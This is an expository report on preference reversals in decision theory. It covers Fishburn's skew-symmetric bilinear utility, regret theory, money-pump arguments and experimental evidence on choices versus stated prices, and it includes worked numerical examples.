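This is positive exactly when p has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is therefore the special case in which a pair's score is the difference between two separate scores.

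If we assume only that the preferences form a weak order, Fishburn proves that φ must have the form

φ(p, q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p),

where u and w are both linear and w is positive, except possibly at a best or worst lottery. Dividing by w(p)w(q) shows that p ≻ q exactly when u(p)/w(p) > u(q)/w(q). This ratio is weighted utility, with u(x) equal to the earlier w(x)v(x). So if SSB preferences have a scalar utility over lotteries at all, it is a weighted utility, and by the earlier proof they allow no reversals.

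SSB theory does not cover every scalar utility. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory can violate its convexity axiom because they allow a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be better or worse than both.

### The condition for a reversal

Fishburn finds which functions φ produce reversals by considering the simplest lotteries in which one could occur. Lottery p pays m dollars with probability α, and q pays M dollars with probability β. Each pays nothing otherwise. The prize in q is larger but less likely, so 0 < m < M and α > β. More money is always better, so φ(a, b) is positive when a > b.

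It is easiest to start at the edge of a reversal, where both lotteries have the same certainty equivalent x but the person still prefers p. Since p is as good as x,

αφ(m, x) − (1 − α)φ(x, 0) = 0, so (1 − α)/α = φ(m, x)/φ(x, 0).

In the same way, (1 − β)/β = φ(M, x)/φ(x, 0). The preference for p over q means that

α(1 − β)φ(m, 0) − (1 − α)βφ(M, 0) − αβφ(M, m) > 0.

Now divide by αβ, substitute the two ratios and multiply by φ(x, 0). The probabilities disappear, leaving

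φ(M, x)φ(m, 0) > φ(M, 0)φ(m, x) + φ(M, m)φ(x, 0).

If this inequality holds for some 0 < x < m < M, we can recover the probabilities from the two ratios. Slightly increasing the chance of M then raises the price of q above the price of p while p is still preferred, which is a true reversal. If the inequality never holds, two-outcome lotteries of this kind never produce a reversal in this direction. Weighted utility makes the two sides equal, as expected.

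Fishburn tries the condition on φ(a, b) = (a − b)^γ for a ≥ b, with γ positive. It becomes

[m(M − x)]^γ > [M(m − x)]^γ + [x(M − m)]^γ.

Without the exponents, the two sides are equal, since m(M − x) = M(m − x) + x(M − m). With x = $20, m = $30 and M = $100, for example, 2,400 = 1,000 + 1,400. The square of a sum of two positive numbers is greater than the sum of their squares, and the same is true for any power above 1. For powers below 1, the inequality reverses. The condition therefore holds exactly when γ > 1.

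When γ is 1, φ is a difference of payoffs and the person maximises average money. When γ is below 1, the opposite reversal appears, and some people would choose the lottery with the big prize but put a higher price on the safer one. SSB utility therefore permits reversals in either direction, depending only on the shape of φ. Using it to explain why experiments mostly find one direction requires evidence that φ has the shape that produces that direction.

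With γ above 1, a large gap counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up. The advantage of $100 over nothing exceeds the advantage of $100 over $30 plus the advantage of $30 over nothing. Fishburn's other family of functions can have this feature for a different reason. It is

φ(a, b) = [g(a) − g(b)]f(b) for a ≥ b,

where g is increasing and f is positive and decreasing. A given gain counts for less when the worse of the two results is already good. The condition reduces to f(x) > f(m), which is always true because x is below m, so every function in this family produces reversals.

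### A worked example

The following is an original calculation with an invented function from that family:

φ(a, b) = 20(a − b)/(20 + b) for a ≥ b, and φ(a, b) = −φ(b, a) otherwise.

An advantage of $10 over nothing scores 10, but an advantage of $10 over $20 scores only 5. There are two lotteries and a sure sum:

- p pays $30 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing.
- q pays $100 with probability 0.35, otherwise nothing.
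- s is $20.50 for certain.

The certainty equivalent of p is the sum x at which φ(p, x) = 0. This means that

0.8 × 20(30 − x)/(20 + x) = 0.2x.

At x = 20, both sides equal 4, so c(p) = $20. For q, the equation is

0.35 × 20(100 − x)/(20 + x) = 0.65x,

which simplifies to 0.65x² + 20x − 700 = 0 and gives c(q) ≈ $20.86. The person puts the higher price on q. The direct comparison between p and q depends on four pairs of results:

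| p pays | q pays | Probability | φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | 0.28 | −28 | −7.84 |
| $30 | nothing | 0.52 | 30 | 15.60 |
| nothing | $100 | 0.07 | −100 | −7.00 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.13 | 0 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to φ(p, q) = 0.76, so the person prefers p despite pricing it 86 cents lower. The sure sum completes the cycle:

- φ(q, s) = 0.35 × 20(79.50)/40.50 − 0.65 × 20.50 ≈ 0.42, so q ≻ s.
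- φ(s, p) = 0.2 × 20.50 − 0.8 × 20(9.50)/40.50 ≈ 0.35, so s ≻ p.

The three preferences therefore form a cycle, p ≻ q ≻ s ≻ p, which no scalar utility can represent, though a single function of pairs represents them all.

The cycle arises because the value of q's $100 prize depends on what it is compared with. The prize scores about 39 against the sure $20.50 but only 28 against $30, which is what p usually pays. Winning nothing with q also scores worse against p's $30 (−30) than against the sure sum (−20.50). One time in five p pays nothing, which favours q, but that is not often enough to make up the difference.

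The effect is small. If we keep p and the $100 prize but vary the chance of winning that prize, a reversal occurs only when the chance is between 33.3% and about 36.1%. Even at the top of this range, the price of q is only $1.45 above the price of p. The function also doesn't fit Fishburn's informal example. It gives his safer lottery a price of about $24 and his riskier one about $18, so the preferred lottery also has the higher price. We would need a different φ to fit his groups' answers. The example with p and q shows that reversals are consistent with the axioms, but not how common or large they are in practice.

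The same function also violates independence. It ranks $20 for certain above a 60% chance of $40, with φ = 2. If we cut both chances to a quarter, it ranks the 15% chance of $40 above the 25% chance of $20, with φ = 0.625. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern with $3,000 and $4,000. An SSB preference that violates transitivity must also violate independence, because SSB preferences that satisfy independence are always transitive and so reduce to expected utility, as Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) note in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*.

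Hara and colleagues show that reversals can also occur when preferences satisfy independence and contain no cycles of strict preference, if a lottery's price is the least the owner would accept. Suppose someone finds every sum from $20 to $22 as good as p, and so would sell it for $20. They prefer p to q, but they also prefer q to any sum below $21, so they price q higher than p. Then p ≻ q ≻ $20.50, but $20.50 ~ p, so the strict preferences don't form a cycle. The preferences are still not a weak order, so no scalar utility represents them. A reversal therefore rules out a scalar utility, but by itself it is not evidence for SSB utility.

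### Regret and the joint distribution

Regret theory, proposed independently in 1982 by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, offers a psychological reason for scoring pairs of outcomes. After choosing, a person compares what they got with what the other option would have given them. If they expect this comparison to bring regret or satisfaction, they can take that into account when they decide.

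The theory describes options as acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as each number on a roulette wheel. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, give the rule as follows. Act X is at least as good as act Y exactly when

Σᵢ p(sᵢ)ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ 0,

where p(sᵢ) is the probability of state i, xᵢ and yᵢ are what the two acts pay in that state, and ψ measures regret or satisfaction. If the lotteries are independent, the pair (x, y) occurs with probability p(x)q(y), and the sum becomes the SSB formula with φ = ψ.

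*Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) separates the value of money from the effect of regret by defining ψ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)), where u is an increasing utility function and Q is an increasing skew-symmetric function. The function in the worked example has this form, with u(x) = log(20 + x) and Q(d) = 20(e^d − 1) for d ≥ 0. This Q makes large differences in utility count more than proportionally.

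SSB utility and regret theory differ when the lotteries are not independent. In the next table, also calculated for this report, the winning chances of p and q stay at 80% and 35%, but how often they win together changes.

| Relation between the wins | Both win | Only p wins | Only q wins | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q wins only if p does | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 3.70 | p |
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.76 | p |
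| As little overlap as possible | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −4.70 | q |

The certainty equivalents are the same in every row, since a sure sum pays the same whatever the lottery's outcome. So the reversal occurs in the first two rows but not in the third, where the person chooses q and prices it higher. Someone with these preferences cannot say which of p and q they prefer until they know how the outcomes of the two lotteries are related.

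Descriptions of gambles often omit how the options' outcomes are related. For example, two treatment plans may state their success rates without saying whether they would help the same patients. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows formally that when a person sees only the odds of each option, applying a regret-type utility requires a joint distribution for the outcomes, and the resulting pairwise preferences over lotteries can be intransitive. However, the preferences are transitive over a richer set of alternatives, in which each result is paired with what the other choice would have produced.

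Bikhchandani and Segal object that outcome-by-outcome regret makes little psychological sense for independent gambles. Someone who loses at roulette may regret not having played craps, but is unlikely to compare the loss with each possible roll of dice they never saw. Bikhchandani and Segal propose that people compare the outcome they got with the other lottery as a whole.

This objection to SSB utility is weaker than it might seem, because SSB utility already involves comparing single outcomes with whole lotteries. The average of φ(x, y) over the outcomes y of q, written φ(x, q), compares the outcome x with the lottery q, and φ(p, q) is the average of φ(x, q) over the outcomes x of p. A person who feels regret about the lottery they passed up could therefore have SSB preferences. They could also have other kinds of preferences, because their regret need not be linear in the probabilities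 of q.

### When regret is transitive

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) conclude in *Transitive regret* that regret theory can satisfy transitivity only if it reduces to expected utility. A short argument confirms this for the additive rule above.

Take any three outcomes a, b and c, and three equally likely states. Consider acts that pay (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) in those states. Comparing the first with the second gives

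⅓[ψ(a, b) + ψ(b, c) + ψ(c, a)].

Comparing the second act with the third, or the third with the first, gives the same three terms in a different order. The acts form a cycle unless these terms add up to zero. Transitivity therefore requires ψ(a, c) = ψ(a, b) + ψ(b, c) for all outcomes a, b and c. Setting u(a) = ψ(a, 0) gives ψ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b), which is expected utility.

Fishburn has an example of the same kind with four equally likely states:

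| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| B | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| D | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each act pays $1,000 more than the next in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth, and D compares with A in the same way. Someone who favors the act that pays more in most states prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. With ψ(a, b) = (a − b)^γ and γ above 1, the $3,000 loss outweighs the three $1,000 gains, so the cycle reverses. All four acts are identical as lotteries, so SSB utility treats them as equally good.

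Bikhchandani and Segal's theorem covers any increasing rule for combining regret across states, not just the additive one. The published proof relies on the proposition that acts with the same distribution of outcomes must be equally good, but Chang and Liu (2024) give counterexamples to it in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*. The theorem, unlike the proposition, assumes that the person can rank every pair of acts. With that assumption and equally likely states, we can restore the step. If an act were better than some rearrangement of its outcomes across states, repeating the rearrangement would produce a chain of ever worse acts that eventually returned to the original. The additive result, which is the one that bears on SSB utility, doesn't depend on the disputed proposition.

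The theorem does not hold for independent lotteries. For these, weighted utility fits the regret formula, with ψ(x, y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x), and is transitive without being expected utility. The argument with rearranged acts fails because the acts are all the same lottery. Bikhchandani and Segal themselves note this exception in their 2014 paper and attribute it to Machina. Even so, *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) uses a theorem of Fishburn's to show that only one special form of its regret function makes preferences between lotteries transitive.

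### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the person in the worked example owns p and judges each fee on its own. They prefer s to p, so they will pay 10 cents to swap p for s. They will then pay another 10 cents to swap s for q, and another 10 to swap q for p. They end up with the lottery they started with and 30 cents less, and the trader can begin again.

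Fishburn agrees that it would be irrational to lose money this way, but denies that people with cyclic preferences must do so. The pump adds a sequence of trades, with room for strategy and deception, to a question about which of two things a person prefers. A sensible person who understood the scheme would refuse to play, whatever their pairwise preferences. This seems right, but it means that the person must refuse some swap they would accept if it were offered alone, so we can't always predict what they will do from their pairwise preferences.

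Fishburn also replies that people can choose in more ways than the argument allows. Faced with p, q and s together, they could also consider mixtures of the three, and some mixture may be at least as good as every other option. Brandl and Brandt add that the pump works by never offering the three lotteries and their mixtures together. They also quote Fishburn's later remark that the pump "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world".

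The appeal to mixtures works only if the person can commit to one. After the draw, they hold p, q or s, and they prefer one of the others to whichever they hold. A trader can then start the pump as before. So the mixture settles what to choose, but the person still needs foresight to protect themselves against the trader.

The money pump is therefore a good argument against acting on each pairwise preference as it comes up, and a weaker one against having such preferences. Fishburn gives an example in which they seem natural. Someone compares chances of a pay rise, with no rise otherwise:

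- a 90% chance of 6%,
- a 72% chance of 8%,
- a 61% chance of 10%.

They may prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, because two extra percentage points are not worth the added risk, but prefer the third to the first, because four extra points are worth it. An SSB function that depends only on the difference between two rises can represent this cycle. Fishburn uses scores of 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8 for differences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, which gives margins of about 0.16, 0.05 and 0.14 for the three preferences.

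A defender of transitivity could reply that this person has not thought hard enough about what a pay rise is worth, and the example doesn't rule that out. Fishburn also cites a 1954 study in which the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction, which May explained as choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three counts. Random errors would have produced about as many cycles in each direction. The result shows that people can reach a cycle by following a consistent rule, though that rule may be a bad one.

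Even if cycles are common in small gambles, they may not extend to important decisions. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, construct a regret model in which attitudes to transitivity can differ between similar options and very different ones. They argue that intransitive choices in the laboratory need not imply intransitive choices about investments or insurance. The model establishes only that this difference is possible, and data are needed to determine whether it occurs.

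### Weak and strong reversals

Fishburn's defence of intransitivity does not extend to strong reversals, in which the price of q is at least as high as p's largest possible payoff. SSB utility excludes these if φ(x, y) never falls as x rises, so that a larger payoff never compares less favourably with y.

To see why, let m be the largest payoff of p, and suppose that p ≻ q but c(q) ≥ m. Then

0 < φ(p, q) ≤ φ(m, q) ≤ φ(c(q), q) = 0.

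The first inequality is the preference for p. The second holds because replacing every payoff of p with m cannot make p worse, and the third holds because c(q) is at least m. The final equality is the definition of a certainty equivalent. Since 0 cannot be less than 0, there is no such reversal. The function in the worked example satisfies the condition, and its highest price for q in a reversal, about $21.45, is below the $30 that p can pay.

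The same condition also ensures that the person never prefers a plainly worse lottery, because if p is q with some payoffs raised, then φ(p, q) ≥ φ(q, q) = 0. SSB preferences can therefore be cyclic and still be consistent with every such improvement.

Fishburn's case against strong reversals uses transitivity, since it ranks q above p by comparing both with a sure $30. Yet he rejects the inference from q ≻ $20.50 and $20.50 ≻ p to q ≻ p. Aguiar and colleagues offer a reason for treating the two inferences differently when they discuss a similar condition for bundles of goods. If one bundle contains at least as much of everything as another, and more of something, the consumer can be sure that it is better. They can therefore rely on that comparison more than on a close judgement between bundles with different strengths.

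A sure $30 beats p in the same obvious way, since p never pays more and sometimes pays nothing. A sure $20.50 does not, because p usually pays $30. The person must weigh the likely larger payoff against the risk of getting nothing, and in SSB theory the result can depend on which options they are comparing. This gives Fishburn a principled way to distinguish the two kinds of comparison, but it doesn't show that weak reversals are rational. A critic can accept that obvious comparisons are the safest to chain together and still hold that any considered preferences should be consistent.

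An SSB utility that always favours more money cannot account for strong reversals. Fishburn notes that the experiments he cites give no separate counts of weak and strong reversals, but he thinks at least some were probably strong. Explaining those requires something else, such as an account of how people arrive at a price.

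## What experiments on people say about the cause of reversals

An experiment records a choice and two stated prices, and a stated price may differ from the person's certainty equivalent. If someone chooses p but puts a higher price on q, their preferences may be cyclic. But the payment rules may have given them a reason to misstate a price, or they may judge lotteries differently when choosing than when pricing. They may also just be inconsistent, as people often are when they answer the same question twice. Of these explanations, only cyclic preferences rule out a scalar utility for the choices themselves.

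### The original experiments

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students first chose between pairs of bets, each with a safer bet that had better odds and a riskier bet that had a bigger prize, and later priced each bet separately. In the largest experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Across the experiments, some students stated selling prices and others buying prices, and some played the bets for real while others earned an hourly wage.

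In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas. They found reversals there too, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that make money.

The direction of the reversals matters more than their number. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that people rarely choose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one.

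The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear with better incentives and controls. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In the first, 44 students answered for a flat fee and 46 played for real money. When students chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher at most 13% of the time.

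Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, doubts that incentives made reversals more common, as these figures seem to show. Fewer students chose the safer bet when the money was real, which changes the total from which the percentage is calculated. As a share of all answers, the usual reversals stayed at roughly a quarter in both groups.

### How a pricing procedure can create reversals

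Most of these experiments compare direct choices with the selling version of a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, as Collins and James (2015) note. It works as follows:

1. A person owns a lottery and states the lowest price at which they would sell it.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the lottery and receives the offer. Otherwise they keep the lottery and play it.

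The stated price determines whether the person sells, but not how much they receive. Suppose their certainty equivalent is $25. If they state $30, they will turn down an offer of $28, which they would rather have than the lottery. If they state $20, they will have to accept an offer of $22, which they like less than the lottery. So it seems best to state $25.

This argument considers one offer at a time. But the person states a price before they know the offer, so each price gives them a different lottery over all the possible outcomes. The argument works if their preferences satisfy independence, because the other possible offers then don't affect whether they should sell at this one. Karni and Safra showed that the argument can fail for someone with rank-dependent utility, even though their preferences are transitive.

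In an invented example, lottery q pays $4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The person's utility is linear in money, and they transform probabilities so that τ(0.6) = 0.5, τ(0.8) = 0.7 and τ(0.85) = 0.74. The certainty equivalent of q is therefore 0.7 × $4,000 = $2,800, so in a direct choice the person takes a sure $2,900 over q.

Now suppose that the offer for q is $3,000 with probability 0.25 and zero otherwise. The person can do one of two things:

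- State a price above $3,000. They always keep q, which is worth $2,800 to them.
- State a positive price of $3,000 or less. They end up with $4,000 with probability 0.6, $3,000 with probability 0.25 and nothing with probability 0.15. This is worth 0.5 × $4,000 + (0.74 − 0.5) × $3,000 = $2,720.

They do better by stating a price above $3,000, although q is worth only $2,800 to them. They would sell the sure $2,900 for $3,000, so they price it at no more than $3,000. This looks like a preference reversal, even though their preferences contain no cycle. A guaranteed $3,000 is attractive because it removes all risk, but selling at $3,000 in this procedure still leaves a 15% chance of nothing.

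The economist Charles Holt raised a similar problem with how experimenters pay participants. Experimenters often pick one question at random at the end and pay only for that one. This makes the whole session a single lottery, so someone who violates independence may have reason to let their answer to one question depend on their answer to another.

Both arguments assume that people treat a procedure with several stages as one lottery, which Kahneman and Tversky's marble experiment makes doubtful.

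Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this more directly in 1990, with a payment rule that used prices only to rank lotteries. As Loomes and Pogrebna describe it, the experimenters drew a pair of lotteries at the end of a session with real payoffs. The participant then played either the lottery they had chosen or the one they had priced higher, with a 50% chance of each.

Under this rule, someone who chooses p but prices q higher gets an even chance of p or q, and so does someone who chooses q but prices p higher. So even people who like such mixtures have no reason to make one kind of reversal more often than the other. Reversals still appeared, and in the usual direction.

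In 2004, Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer published an experiment designed to control for the same explanations. Braga concludes that their results and those of Tversky and colleagues contradict Holt's account, Karni and Safra's account, and the one based on regret theory. The pricing procedure may still distort prices in experiments that use it, but reversals don't depend on it.

### Overpricing the riskier lottery

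Tversky and colleagues also tried to measure how much each cause contributes. Their participants chose between each lottery and a sure sum X, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. The analysis covers reversals in which X lay between the two stated prices, so that the person chose p over q but priced q above X and p below it. The choices that involve X then show which answer is out of line:

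| Choice between q and X | Choice between p and X | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | X | Cyclic preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | Price of q too high | 65.5% |
| q | p | Price of p too low | 6.1% |
| X | p | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In 84% of these reversals, the person priced q above X but then preferred X to q. This violates procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of asking about a preference produce the same ranking.

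Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that reversals might occur because people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. If they adjust too little when pricing, they set prices too high for bets with large prizes.

Fishburn's example shows how small the error can be. Suppose a person's certainty equivalents are $25 for p, the 90% chance of $30, and $20 for q, the 30% chance of $100, so they choose p. When pricing, they start at the prize and move only 90% of the way to the certainty equivalent. They price p at $30 − 0.9 × $5 = $25.50 and q at $100 − 0.9 × $80 = $28. These prices are close to the ones Fishburn reported, and the underlying preferences are transitive.

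Insufficient adjustment can also explain strong reversals, which SSB utility rules out if more money is always better. If the person moves only 80% of the way, they price q at $36, more than p can pay.

Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about the percentages. The payment rule rewarded people for ranking the lotteries correctly but not for stating accurate amounts, so calling a price too high or too low is risky. Fixed values of X may miss the range in which a particular person's preferences are cyclic.

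This second problem affects the split itself. A reversal enters the table only if X falls between the two prices, which is more likely when the prices are far apart. In the worked example of SSB utility, the certainty equivalents differed by only 86 cents, so most fixed sums would fall outside that gap. Mispricing can produce much larger gaps. The 10% may therefore understate how often cyclic preferences cause reversals, although random mistakes in the three choices could produce some apparent cycles.

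Raphael Bostic and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 1990 by adjusting the sure sums to each person's earlier choices. Loomes and Pogrebna report that cycles were less common than ordinary reversals in Bostic's first experiment, but two of the four pairs of bets still produced more cycles in the usual direction than in the other. The asymmetry was weaker still in the second experiment, which had only 21 participants.

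### Looking for cycles in choices alone

If cyclic preferences cause reversals, people should choose p over q, q over some sure sum, and that sum over p, even when they aren't asked to price anything. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 1991 that cycles in this direction outnumbered cycles in the opposite direction. But most sets of answers contained no cycle, and Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti argued in 1993 that random error might account for the difference.

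Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, estimated the errors separately. Their participants, 127 students and 162 people recruited online, chose between a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50 and a sure $37. Two other sets of options had slightly different amounts. The students answered each question four times and the online group twice.

Their model assumes that each person has a fixed preference for every pair, and these preferences may be cyclic. Each question has its own error rate e. Someone who answers the same question twice contradicts themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever they prefer. The students contradicted themselves about 13% of the time, which implies an average error rate of 7%.

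In the set with the sure $37, one student gave the cycle that corresponds to the usual reversal all four times, and nobody gave the opposite cycle all four times. The model's estimate of the share of people with cyclic preferences was about 2% or less, and a version of the model with no such people fitted about as well in all nine tests. Birnbaum and Schmidt calculate that they could have rejected that version if three people had consistently given the cycle being tested for.

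However, they chose the amounts to test two theories that predict the opposite cycle. For someone whose preferences match the function φ in the worked example of SSB utility, the certainty equivalent is about $37.80 for the 90% chance of $50 and about $29 for the 50% chance of $100. That person would also pick the 90% chance of $50 in a direct choice. They would not show a cycle in any of the three sets, so the result is weak evidence against preferences of that kind.

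Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this by measuring 54 students' preferences first and then building the choices around them. They looked for an amount x₁ that made these two options equally good:

- x₁ with probability 1/3, otherwise €11.
- €20 with probability 1/3, otherwise €16.

They then put x₁ in place of €20 to find x₂, and continued up to x₅. Under regret theory, every step from one amount to the next offsets the same advantage, that of €16 over €11. All the steps therefore have the same value of ψ, the function that scores pairs of outcomes. The next table shows one of the 14 sets of choices they built from these amounts, with three equally likely states:

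| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A is two steps better than B in one state and one step worse in each of the other two. The same is true of B compared with C, and of C compared with A. If a person gives one two-step gap more weight than two one-step gaps, they should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The students' other answers suggested that 35 of the 50 whose data Baillon and colleagues used weighted gaps this way.

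Few cycles appeared. Between 5.6% and 18.6% of students gave cyclic answers, depending on the set, whereas tossing a coin for each choice would produce 25%. The predicted cycle was no more common than its opposite, and a model that allowed only transitive preferences and random errors fitted about as well as one that also allowed cyclic preferences. None of the ten students whose measured functions departed most clearly from expected utility gave more than three cycles, when the theory predicted 14. But these students gave more cycles the further their functions departed from expected utility, so there may be a weak effect.

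Prospect theory correctly predicted 55.9% of the choices, and the regret model 49.6%, no better than chance. This is strong evidence against regret theory as an account of most people's choices. It is less direct evidence about SSB utility, because SSB utility compares lotteries only by the odds of each payoff, and the students could also see what both options paid in the same state.

### Using response times to find cycles

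All these tests depend on assumptions about error, because choice frequencies alone can't establish which option someone prefers on average. Someone who chooses x over y 60% of the time may prefer x, but they may also prefer y on average if they often lean slightly towards x and occasionally lean strongly towards y.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to identify preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise. People tend to decide faster when they lean more strongly towards one option, so occasional strong leanings towards y should produce fast choices of y. They infer a preference for x only if the person chose x at least as often as y within every time limit, whether one second, two seconds or any other. Leanings above any given strength then favour x at least as often as y, so the average leaning must favour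 x.

In the first of two earlier datasets, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, and in the second, 30 people each made 200. The method identified a preference in 57% of choices in the first dataset and 77% in the second. A set of lotteries could be checked for a cycle only if the method identified every preference needed. For the average person, 19% of these sets were cyclic in the first dataset and 14% in the second.

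In many cycles, people repeatedly accepted slightly less money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for much more money, which brought them back to where they started. This closely resembles Fishburn's example of the pay rises.

The result holds for a much wider range of noise than Birnbaum and Schmidt's model allows. But the theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, and the data contain at most a few dozen repetitions of each choice, so some of the cycles could be due to chance. The original researchers had also selected the lotteries to look for intransitivity. None of the lotteries was a sure sum, so the cycles are not the kind that would explain a reversal between choices and prices. The study makes it plausible that some people have cyclic preferences, but not that these preferences cause most reversals.

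### Noise and hard comparisons

Random errors can produce many more reversals in one direction than in the other, even when everyone has the same stable, transitive preferences. Suppose everyone prefers p to q and chooses p 90% of the time, but prices p higher only 55% of the time because pricing is harder. If the errors are independent, people will choose p but price q higher, which is the usual reversal, 0.9 × 0.45 = 40.5% of the time, and they will make the opposite reversal 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5% of the time.

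Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a more general error model, which Braga examines in detail. Let t be the proportion of people who truly prefer p, r the chance that a person chooses the wrong lottery, and s the chance that they price the wrong one higher. The usual reversals exceed the opposite ones by

(2t − 1)(s − r)

as a share of all answers. An asymmetry in the usual direction therefore appears whenever most people prefer the safer lottery and make more mistakes in pricing than in choosing.

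Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected this model, and the consistency of their students' reversals is a good reason to doubt it. If pricing errors are independent and occur at most half the time, someone who prefers the safer bet in three pairs has at most a 12.5% chance of pricing the riskier bet higher in all three. But in the largest experiment, 73% of students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

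Errors could be lopsided, however. Braga considers a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. If people price each bet at a random amount between zero and its prize, the £32 bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time. Three quarters of its possible prices are above £8, and the rest are equally likely to be higher or lower than the other bet's price. This error comes from guessing, but it has the same effect as a systematic pricing bias, and asking more often would not remove it.

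Loomes and Pogrebna tested the role of noise by inferring certainty equivalents from repeated choices instead of asking for prices. If someone usually prefers a lottery to $20 but usually prefers $25 to the lottery, its certainty equivalent is between $20 and $25. With values inferred this way, the usual reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. When the same people stated prices under a standard incentive procedure, they showed a strong pattern of reversals.

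This is the best evidence here that most reversals come from how people price bets. Noise affected the choices too, but they were mostly consistent with one another. Unlike Tversky and colleagues, Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overpriced all the bets, including the safer ones.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* attributes reversals to a combination of noise and bias. A lottery is hard to compare with a sure sum when people must weigh a higher payoff against a lower chance of getting it. In a direct choice, this difficulty makes people less consistent but does not favour either option. When people instead value the lottery by working through a list of prices, the difficulty pulls their answers towards the middle of the list. For example, the middle of a list from $0 to $100 is $50, far above the average payoff of Fishburn's q.

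The theory predicts that changing the unit in which people value lotteries will change the pattern of reversals. In one experiment, participants stated the probability of winning a fixed prize that they considered as good as the lottery. Overall, reversals between choices and valuations disappeared. This result is hard to explain if people have a fixed tendency to overvalue riskier lotteries. A simpler explanation, that people focus on payoffs when they answer in money and on probabilities when they answer in probabilities, also predicts a change in this direction, so the result does not distinguish it from the theory.

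*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of choices and valuations, casts doubt on how much there is to explain. It covers 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of them, people were more likely to favour the safer option when choosing than their valuations implied.

If people's preferences are stable and the noise in their responses is symmetric, anyone who prefers the safer option should favour it more than half the time in both tasks. The two rates can differ because one task may be noisier. Even under the strictest assumptions O'Donoghue and colleagues consider about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones conflict significantly with stable preferences.

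Overall percentages are a weak test, so preferences may still be unstable in the other experiments. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. Choices tended to show more risk aversion than valuations when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, but less when the lottery had three outcomes. The difference had no consistent direction when people compared one two-outcome lottery with another.

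These results cast doubt on the general claim that people are more cautious when they choose between options than when they value them. They do not directly test whether people overstate selling prices, because a valuation in this work can be any number that makes two options equally good, such as the size of a missing prize in one of them.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of answer to trust when they test independence. If choices follow expected utility with random noise of a fixed size, lowering both lotteries' chances of winning shrinks the difference in utility but not the noise. In a Bradley-Terry model, dividing both chances by four reduces a utility gap of 1 to 0.25, and the probability of choosing the better lottery falls from 73% to 56%. If the safer lottery is the better one, more people then switch to the riskier one, which looks like a violation of independence even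 though everyone's underlying preferences follow expected utility.

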